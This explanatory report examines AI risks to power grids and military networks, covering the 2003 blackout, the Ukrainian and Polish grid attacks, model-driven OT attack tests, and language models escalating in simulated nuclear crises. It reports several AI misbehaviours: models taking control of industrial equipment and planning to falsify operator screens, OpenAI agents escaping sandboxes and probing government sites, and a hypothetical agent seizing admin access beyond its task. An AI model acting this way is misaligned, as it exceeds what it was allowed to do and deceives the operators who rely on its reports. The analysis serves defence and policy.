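An AI system could probably use up the margin most easily by giving bad advice, because that requires no permission to control anything. If a forecasting model underestimates the evening's demand by 1.5 GW, operators may schedule too few power stations. Like a hospital's predictive model, a forecasting model can become less accurate as conditions change, for example after many households install solar panels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists this loss of accuracy among the risks of AI in OT, along with false alarms that distract staff and overreliance on AI.

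An agent with permission to change settings could do harm more directly. Protective relays disconnect a line or generator when they detect a fault. If an agent makes a relay too sensitive, it may disconnect a healthy line when demand is high, and if the relay is not sensitive enough, a fault may destroy a transformer. Either setting could stay in place for months before high demand or a fault exposes it. A switching error, such as disconnecting the wrong line, takes effect at once because the line's power shifts to neighbouring lines.

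Operators see the grid mostly through measurements, so false readings can lead them to make the wrong decision even when their reasoning is sound. An AI system that fills in missing sensor readings might supply a plausible number for a line that has failed. An attacker could also falsify readings deliberately. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* describes how a model trained on a network's own data could generate false readings that cause the system to make damaging adjustments. Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* recounts how Stuxnet, malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, had already fed operators false data. Operators can catch some false readings by checking whether they are physically possible.

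An AI system could also disturb the grid without accessing the grid operator's computers. About 214,000 electric car chargers, each drawing 7 kW, together draw 1.5 GW. If software agents start them all when a cheap tariff begins, the frequency falls as fast as it did in the earlier example of a power station failure. Grid operators can prepare for a rise that comes at the same time every night. They would have more trouble if a software update or a shared AI model made the chargers react together to something unexpected, and they would see only a jump in demand.

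The AI agents that buy and sell electricity could also act together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considers herding and tacit collusion among AI agents in a future electricity market. Economists have studied the same problems in financial markets. The paper's scenarios can help people decide what to test, but they do not show how likely the problems are.

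It is unclear how much authority AI systems have in grid control rooms today. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a survey of industrial organisations, found that 5.0% of respondents were using AI agents in production for operational technology (OT) security. Only 11.9% had formally reviewed which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. These figures are a weak guide to how operators run the grid, because the question about agents covered only security work and two of the survey's sponsors, Nozomi and BlastWave, sell OT security products.

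The US government is preparing for wider use of AI in the power grid, and has worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to build two systems for testing it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes the first, which evaluates models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the second, which extends this testing to language models and agents.

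### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, published in 2004, traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy did not know that their alarms had stopped working.

FirstEnergy's control room relied on software that raised an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit. The alarm function stopped working at 14:14. Operators could still open their usual screens and had no warning that the alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

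The main server running the alarm function failed at 14:41, and the backup server failed at 14:54. Automatic messages alerted FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the server by 15:08. The alarms were still not working, but the IT staff did not check this with the control room.

Meanwhile, the grid was getting weaker. A generating unit near Cleveland had shut down at 13:31, so the region was importing more power over its lines. Power lines sag as they heat up, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to some of its lines. Three major lines touched trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

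The operators did get warnings by telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about the brief disconnection of a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators discounted the call because their own system had shown no such event. After more calls, they realised at about 15:42 that the alarms were not working, almost an hour and a half after the failure.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of the region's grid, should have caught the problem. It had a program that estimated the grid's condition every few minutes, but an analyst had turned off the program's automatic schedule to fix a problem and then forgot to turn it back on. After further trouble with its data, the program was not fully working again until 16:04.

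Two minutes later, just before 16:06, a relay misread the heavy load and low voltage as a short circuit and disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star. By then it was too late to stop the blackout from spreading. Power surged along other routes, and relays across the region disconnected more lines and generators. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down. Parts of the United States waited up to four days for power.

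The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed might have prevented the wider blackout. That would have left many local people without electricity, and FirstEnergy's operators could not have made that decision while they believed the grid was healthy.

Engineers at General Electric, which supplied the alarm software, needed weeks to find the cause of the failure. Two parts of the program could try to change the same data at once. The software was not AI, but an AI system that filters or ranks alarms could leave operators in the same position if it misclassified a series of real warnings as unimportant.

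Failed alarms were also far from the only cause of the blackout. If FirstEnergy had trimmed its trees, or if MISO's program had been running, the alarm failure might have led to nothing more than a maintenance ticket. A similar AI failure on an ordinary day could do no harm, and then nobody would have much reason to look for it.

### What human attackers have achieved

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to open circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They had entered the companies' networks months earlier. Staff restored power by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

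Almost a year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour through a single high-voltage substation. This time their malware could send the switching commands by itself. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which could have led to physical damage when staff restored the power, but that part of the attack failed.

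The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 reached more places but did not cause a blackout. According to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, the attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged equipment that the grid company used to communicate with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers failed to interrupt the heat supply.

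TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* attributes the Polish attack to Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, but CERT Polska pointed to a different Russian-linked group. Earlier in 2025, pro-Russian hackers had tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden, according to SANS Institute's *SEC536*.

Intruders have caused outages lasting hours, but none of these attacks caused a regional collapse like the one in 2003. Attackers can keep a single power station out of service for longer. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in the six months before October 2026, attackers took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days and disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents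 to AI.

### What AI models can do with industrial equipment

The strongest evidence that AI models can operate industrial equipment comes from tests that Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, published on 6 October 2026. The firm built an isolated copy of a factory network in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of IT and operational technology (OT) devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It told the models which parts of the network were in scope and gave them general directions, but no program code, engineering documents or specialist guidance on OT.

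The models achieved the objective in all eight scenarios. In one run, a model went from breaching the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another scenario, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it.

The models also recovered from mistakes. One altered the wrong version of an operator's display, saw that nothing had changed, worked out which version the control room was using and succeeded on the next attempt. The same model found that a single SCADA gateway was already connected to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified. It concluded that it could send commands to those controllers and "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that this was only an inference. The test did not deceive a real operator.

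The tests give only limited evidence about AI systems working alone because, according to Infocom, the models had to stop for permission before exploiting any security flaw or doing anything with a physical effect. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the equipment, and it did not name the two models it used, which came from leading developers. It calls the results preliminary, and because it sells cybersecurity services, independent tests would be valuable.

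The factory's firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or blocked some of their actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models found a way around the defences.

The security company Frenos ran many more tests, but in a simulation. It tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Of the 16,980 tests, 13,884 were single decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, and 576 were simulated runs (Yeni Şafak, *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*).

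Frenos gave each model information about the target, the access it started with, the available actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would work. Results varied enormously, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*:

| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
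| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Only the three best models reached a success rate of about 90%, and they were only planning, with information that an attacker would normally have to collect. Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed privileges that the model did not have. Frenos did not test whether a model could find a real power station, enter its network and carry out the plan. However, its set-up was fairly simple, and one of its founders thinks better tools could have improved the scores.

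UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested whether seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could carry out attacks on simulated networks. One was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other was a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models used during the task brought a similar gain in performance. AISI saw no sign of this levelling off, so an attacker with more money could get further with the same model.

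A newer AISI test, Zero Energy, simulates the office and research network of a fictional company and, despite its name, has no industrial equipment. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and cost $168.

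AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error made the task easier than intended. Still, an attacker may have to get through a power company's office network to reach its control systems, and Zero Energy was better protected than AISI's earlier networks.

Defenders can use these abilities too. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, aiming to find weaknesses before attackers did.

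### The Mexican water utility

In January 2026, a person using Claude to attack Mexican government organisations tried to reach the control systems of a water utility. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* describes Dragos' investigation of the case. The attacker already had access to the utility's office network and asked Claude to map it. Claude identified a server used to monitor and manage industrial equipment and recommended it as a priority target, although nobody had told Claude to look for such equipment.

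The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI did not produce a new kind of exploit, but it reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach. A model could therefore lead an attacker who was interested only in office data towards the water supply, by identifying the equipment before the attacker did.

In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to look for and study Siemens industrial controllers in the United States (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies called this "an active threat", but they described only scouting and preparation.

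### Obstacles in a real grid

A real grid is harder to attack than a laboratory factory. Thousands of utilities run equipment of different makes and ages, so an attack that works at one substation may fail at the next. The attacker must also know what the equipment does and how the rest of the grid will respond. Protective relays can disconnect a generator before it is damaged, and crews can operate much of the equipment by hand.

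The 2026 tests partly weaken the argument from varied equipment. Booz Allen's models dealt with devices from several manufacturers, mostly by using the devices' own commands. A deeper attack, in which the intruder runs their own code on a controller, is still difficult. Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt such an attack from one controller to another, but TechRadar reports that this took a lot of expert help and more than $500 in AI fees for the final stage alone. When they tried to go further, they ruined the controller.

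Forescout expects the cost and expertise required to fall as models improve. The present cost would matter little to a government anyway.

The need for specialist knowledge has weakened more. CSET's report, which predates these tests, argued that machine learning would make skilled attackers better without helping less skilled ones. Booz Allen's models identified equipment and worked out how to use it without OT guidance, and Claude recognised the Mexican server unprompted. But knowing how to operate a controller is different from knowing which lines to disconnect to bring down a region. None of these tests required a model to predict how a real grid would behave after losing several lines. If a grid can survive any single loss, an attacker would have to get several things right together to bring it down.

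Protective relays remain a serious obstacle. One of Booz Allen's models identified a relay as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to interfere with it. This is worrying, but the model did not defeat the protection on a working grid. Relays are less helpful against blackouts than against physical damage, because their job is to protect equipment. In 2003 they did so partly by disconnecting it, which spread the blackout.

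The tests barely touch on manual operation, which ended the 2015 outage in Ukraine. Staff can close a breaker by hand however sophisticated the intruder's software is, but a utility needs enough people near its substations who know how. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Repairs may take much longer than switching. Leo Simonovich, who leads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in POWER that AI can exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. His company sells equipment and services to those operators, but his point is supported by how slowly they replace operational technology.

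An AI system that a utility installs itself would face fewer of these obstacles. It would already have an account, and staff would expect it to recommend or make changes. It could learn how the local grid works from the operator's own documents, so the need for specialist knowledge, which has held back outside attackers, would offer no protection. Relays and manual operation could still limit the damage from its mistakes.

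## What could an AI system do in a military network?

An AI system in a military network could send supplies to the wrong base, put a civilian on a list of targets, or wrongly report that an attack has begun. It could also break into another country's network, where its activity might look like preparation for war. No public evidence shows that an AI system has caused a clash between states. The best evidence about this risk comes from older computer failures, including three false warnings of nuclear attack, and from experiments in which language models play national leaders in a crisis.

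### Offices and supplies

In December 2025 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million users by the end of August, out of about 3 million military and civilian staff. The platform already offered Google's Gemini, and the department was then adding ChatGPT and Grok.

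Staff can also build agents on the platform. They had created 100,000 by April, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In May, *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026), from the news digest AI Brief, gave a higher but less precise figure. These totals don't show how many agents are still in use or how many can change a record.

The NSA and ASD's ACSC advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, in joint guidance that the NSA (2026) recommended to the defence sector. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in six months. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying of the slow start that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that". He may have meant that the department cleared up the confusion,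 not that it ignored the rules.

Most office errors would cause only delay and expense, but some could affect operations. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts misreads a unit's code and sends a squadron's engine parts to another base. The inventory lists the parts as delivered, so headquarters counts 20 aircraft as ready. Headquarters learns that six of them cannot fly only when it orders them to take off.

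### Intelligence and target selection

The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data, and marks possible targets for analysts to review. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes Agent Network, a project to develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

The most detailed public account of AI in target selection is about Israel. In 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had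 to examine each target independently.

A military might never discover such an error. If the list is its only evidence of who a dead man was, it may count him as a militant because he was listed as one. The experiment with radiologists suggests that human review gives less protection when the reviewer has 20 seconds and has already seen the computer's answer.

An intelligence summary can also mislead commanders without containing a false statement. A language model might condense 40 reports about a rival's troop movements and leave out the one about the rival's announced exercise. A commander who read the summary would see an unexplained build-up near the border and might move forces to meet it. Someone would have to read the original reports to notice the omission, but the commander probably wanted a summary because there was no time to read them.

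### Weapons

Some weapons have fired automatically for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a person choosing the target, because a sailor might not react in time.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. The Patriot was not an AI agent, but the two incidents show how little time there may be to correct an automated classification, and that a military may fail to prevent a second error even when it knows about the first.

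Weapon errors are harder to overlook than errors in a supply database because they leave wreckage and casualties, but people could still mistake the cause. A ship's crew that sees its own gun fire might assume the gun detected a real threat, and the other side would probably assume somebody ordered the shot.

### Intrusions that look like preparation for attack

Hackers backed by several governments have used AI in cyber operations. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that AI carried out an estimated 80–90% of the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a tool that queried a language model during operations against Ukrainian targets. Google saw state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran and North Korea misuse Gemini for tasks such as scouting targets and writing deceptive emails.

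Spying and sabotage both require access to a network, so a country that finds an intruder in its air-defence system may be able to tell what the intruder has read, but not what the intruder's government intends to do next. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book. One state may break into another's network only to learn about possible threats, but the second state has good reason to fear an attack. US agencies, for example, judged that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered American infrastructure to prepare for sabotage.

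An agent could make this problem worse by going further than its operator intended. Suppose an intelligence agency tells an agent to find out how a rival's radar stations report faults. The agent gets administrator access because that is the quickest way to read the reports, and it restarts a controller that has stopped responding. The rival's technicians see an intruder take control of their radar and switch part of it off.

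If the agency does not know what its agent did, its government may sincerely deny any interference. The rival, whose logs show the interference, may conclude that the government is lying and would then trust its later assurances less. Finding out who ran the agent could take longer than the crisis lasts.

A company's agent could cause a similar misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents had probed American and Canadian government websites before outside researchers reported them. If an American company's test agent got into a Chinese military supplier, officials in Beijing might find it hard to believe that the US government was not involved.

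States have discovered many intrusions without going to war, because they can expel the intruder, protest, or retaliate in kind. An intrusion into a military personnel database in peacetime would probably lead to one of these responses. The risk of war is much greater when troops are already mobilising and the intruder is in a system that the defender needs to detect an attack.

### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

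On several occasions, officers have received computer warnings of nuclear attacks that were not happening. These cases show how people caught false information before acting on it, and which of their checks would still work if an AI system helped to produce that information.

On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had loaded a test scenario into the live warning system at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Fighter aircraft took off while officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected no missiles.

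On 3 June 1980, displays at US Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Other displays did not match, and the sensors showed no attack. NORAD's routine messages reported zero missiles, but a faulty 46-cent chip in a communications device was changing some of the zeros to twos.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and had not fully trusted the new satellite system. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

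In the American cases, officers relied mainly on sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer. In 1980 the warnings also looked strange because their numbers fluctuated erratically, which should not happen in a real attack. Petrov had less independent evidence, so he relied on his knowledge of nuclear strategy and the system's weaknesses. All of them had at least a few minutes to think.

An AI system could weaken these checks. If one model combined satellite and radar data before officers saw either, two screens could agree because both showed the same mistake. A model trained to remove inconsistencies might have smoothed out the changing numbers in 1980, which were a clue that something was wrong. A language model might also explain five missile launches in terms of Soviet or American strategy, which could make an unlikely attack sound more plausible.

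AI could also help. A program that compared each warning with the original sensor data might have exposed the American errors faster than officers did. To be an independent check, the program would need direct access to the data and could not share software with the system that produced the warning.

People avoided disaster in these cases, but this is weak evidence that they always would. Petrov was uncertain, and another officer might have reported the false alarm as a real attack.

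### Automated systems that react to each other

Two sides' automated systems could escalate a small incident even if each works as its designers intended. A simple model shows how. Suppose country A's system raises A's alert level by *a* points for every point it detects in country B, and B's system responds to A by a factor of *b*. If the original disturbance is *d*, then after *n* complete exchanges it has become:

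*d* × (*a* × *b*)^*n*

If *a* and *b* are both 1.2, each exchange multiplies the disturbance by 1.44, so it grows tenfold in just over six exchanges. At 30 seconds per exchange, that takes about three minutes. If people review every step and each exchange takes an hour, the same growth takes more than six hours, and a leader has time to telephone the other side.

If *b* is instead 0.8, each exchange multiplies the disturbance by 0.96, so it gradually fades. Country A cannot learn from testing its own system whether a disturbance will fade, because that also depends on B's response, which B keeps secret.

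Real alert levels have upper limits, and neither side is known to connect all its forces to one automatic rule. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely such an escalation is, but it shows why systems that each pass their tests could still fail in combination. The flash crash of 2010 involved a similar feedback between trading programs. No authority can pause two opposing armed forces the way an exchange can pause trading for everybody.

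### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behave in a crisis by giving them the roles of military or foreign-policy decision-makers in invented countries. The models could choose actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

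*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

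In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the disputed territory. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A developer who tested it only without a deadline could have concluded that it was restrained.

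Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action and told only that model that the action was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. According to Payne's main text, they twice led GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, although some of the paper's footnotes describe these as the model's own choices. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

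A newer experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models give consistent advice. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that sells services to the US military. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the threat. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 questions five times.

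In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use it. They recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all models, this share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the difference between countries may reflect their actual strategies.

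The answers often changed when a question was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked once would see one recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

A model's behaviour in a game may not predict its behaviour in a command system. People, too, take risks in games that they would avoid in office. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and their rules for winning may have encouraged aggression. The models in Jensen and colleagues' study had to choose from a fixed list and could not consult allies or ask for more information. When the researchers repeated some escalation questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19% of their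 answers.

Neither study compared the models with people facing the same scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, using a simulated US–China crisis, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts. That result doesn't show what experts would do in a real war, or what advice a military would get from its own version of a model. But an organisation that plans to use model advice in a crisis should at least check whether the advice changes when someone repeats the question or adds a deadline.

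### Rules on human control

Rules on military AI mostly concern the final decision to use force. In January 2023 the Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons that can select and attack targets on their own generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defences against fast attacks.

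The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities. Its rules concern weapons, but some of the most consequential errors could be in the reports that lead someone to order an attack.

Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons have a similar gap, because a president can have full control of the decision to use them and still base it on a false warning or a misleading summary. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over this decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some version of this commitment.

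AI companies can also limit how their systems are used, but governments can pressure them. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a dispute in February 2026 in which the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and awarded a contract to OpenAI within hours. A limit in a supplier's contract is weak protection if the military can change suppliers.

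### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called them "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government kept the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The channel could help after an intrusion like the one in the radar example. If an American agency or company discovered that its agent had entered a Chinese network, the US government could tell Beijing which systems the agent had reached and that it was stopping the agent. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, names unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely reason for an alert. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says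 news of an incident that affects nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

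Triolo points out that both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which ones to pass on. But a government can warn only about incidents it has noticed. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and a dangerous military crisis could develop in hours. A warning might also reveal a secret operation or a weakness in a country's defences, so officials would have reason to delay it.

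### Isolation and secrecy

Military networks may be better protected than financial, hospital or power networks. Armed forces keep classified networks separate from the public internet, restrict them to people with security clearance, and employ staff to watch for intruders. A nuclear command system should be much harder to reach than a public website for an agent that escapes from a company's test. Militaries also train people to question orders and warnings, and often require two people for the most dangerous actions.

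Separating military networks has failed to contain malicious software before. In 2008 such software spread through both classified and unclassified US military networks after someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Isolated networks still need software updates and data from outside, and OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a server that supplied software.

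Isolation does little against errors by an AI system that the military installs itself. AI Brief reports that the Pentagon has been expanding agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to make advanced models available on classified networks. Isolation could even remove a safeguard. Anthropic detected misuse of its model in 2025, but a company cannot do this if it cannot observe how customers use its model. The military would have to do that monitoring itself.

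Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it does so. Researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites, but they cannot examine a classified network. Armed forces also have good reasons to hide a failure, since publishing it could help an enemy. American newspapers reported the 1979 false warning soon after it happened, but the public did not learn of the one Petrov received until the 1990s. The lack of known military cases is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a similar lack on public websites would be.

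## Could failure in one network bring down others?

A failure in one network can bring down others, as large power cuts that didn't involve AI have shown. How far it spreads depends on how much the networks rely on each other and whether their backups work independently. AI systems could add to the danger because organisations in different sectors may rely on the same model and agents may act on one another's errors. In the documented incidents of 2026, no AI agent's action caused a failure that spread between the four networks.

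### Four kinds of dependence

In 2001 Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly described four ways in which one infrastructure can depend on another:

- Physical: a hospital needs electricity, and a gas-fired power station needs gas.
- Cyber: a grid control centre needs data from its substations, and a bank needs messages from the payment system.
- Geographic: a flood can cut a power cable and a telephone cable that cross the same bridge.
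- Logical: people's decisions, rules or markets connect the two, as when trouble at one bank leads customers to withdraw money from another.

An AI system can most easily exploit or disrupt the cyber connections between networks, because it works by reading and sending data. Once it has caused a failure, the other kinds of connection can spread it. For example, a wrong command to a substation can leave a hospital without electricity.

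### How a power failure slows its own repair

Suppose an agent's switching error cuts off electricity to a city. Card terminals and cash machines stop at once. The banks' data centres have generators, so their records are safe, but many customers can't get to their money. Hospitals switch to generators too, but clinics without them close, and people who rely on electric oxygen equipment at home start arriving at emergency departments.

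During a power cut, mobile phone masts may keep working for a few hours on batteries. When the batteries run out, ambulance crews, hospital staff and the engineers repairing the grid lose their mobile connections. If the control centre also loses its links to substations, its operators can no longer tell which breakers are open, and they cannot close them remotely. Crews have to drive to each site, and without a working phone or radio they cannot easily confirm that a line is safe to touch. These delays prolong the power cut, which causes more batteries to run out.

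Power grids and communication networks depend on each other, so a failure in one can spread to the other and back again. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) explains that the SCADA systems controlling power stations and substations need a communication network to receive commands, while routers and mobile masts need electricity. In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) developed a way to interrupt this loop. Their method first works out which failures are unavoidable, then redirects the remaining power so that every communication site still connected has enough to run and no line overloads. In many of their simulations, the results were close to the best possible.

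Much of this chain occurred on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Card payments and mobile service failed in many places, and hospitals relied on generators. But most customers had electricity again by the next morning, so losing communications does not necessarily make a blackout uncontrollable.

### When two networks collapse together

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated how much damage two networks can take when each depends on the other. Their result is well known because it is much less than one network could take alone.

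The model represents each network as a set of nodes, such as power stations or computers, joined at random, with an average of *k* links per node. Some nodes fail at random, leaving a share *p* of them intact. In the model, a surviving node works only if it still belongs to the largest connected cluster.

In a single network, the share of nodes that still work, *g*, satisfies:

*g* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kg*))

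The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the working cluster. If *p* is below 1/*k*, the only solution is zero, which means no working cluster remains.

Now suppose every node also depends on one partner in a second network, and the partner depends on it. Both need a link to the working cluster in their own network, so the chance is squared:

*g* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kg*))²

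The two interdependent networks collapse when *p*, the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, is below about 2.46/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per node. With an average of four links per node, a single network survives until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39%.

The collapse is also sudden. With four links per node and 35% removed, 46% of the nodes in the paired networks still work. With 40% removed, none do. The damage spreads in stages:

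1. The initial failures leave 60% of the nodes.
2. Some survivors in the first network are cut off from its largest cluster, which leaves 53%.
3. Their partners in the second network stop working, which cuts off more nodes there and leaves 43%.
4. Those losses return to the first network and leave 39%, then 36% after the next stage, and so on until nothing works.

A single network shrinks gradually towards its threshold, but the interdependent pair still has 31% of its nodes working just before it collapses. An operator who looked only at that figure might think there was some margin left.

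Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected nodes, or hubs, can make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable. Hubs help a single network survive random failures because they hold many other nodes together. In a pair of networks, though, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and if that node is cut off, the hub fails too.

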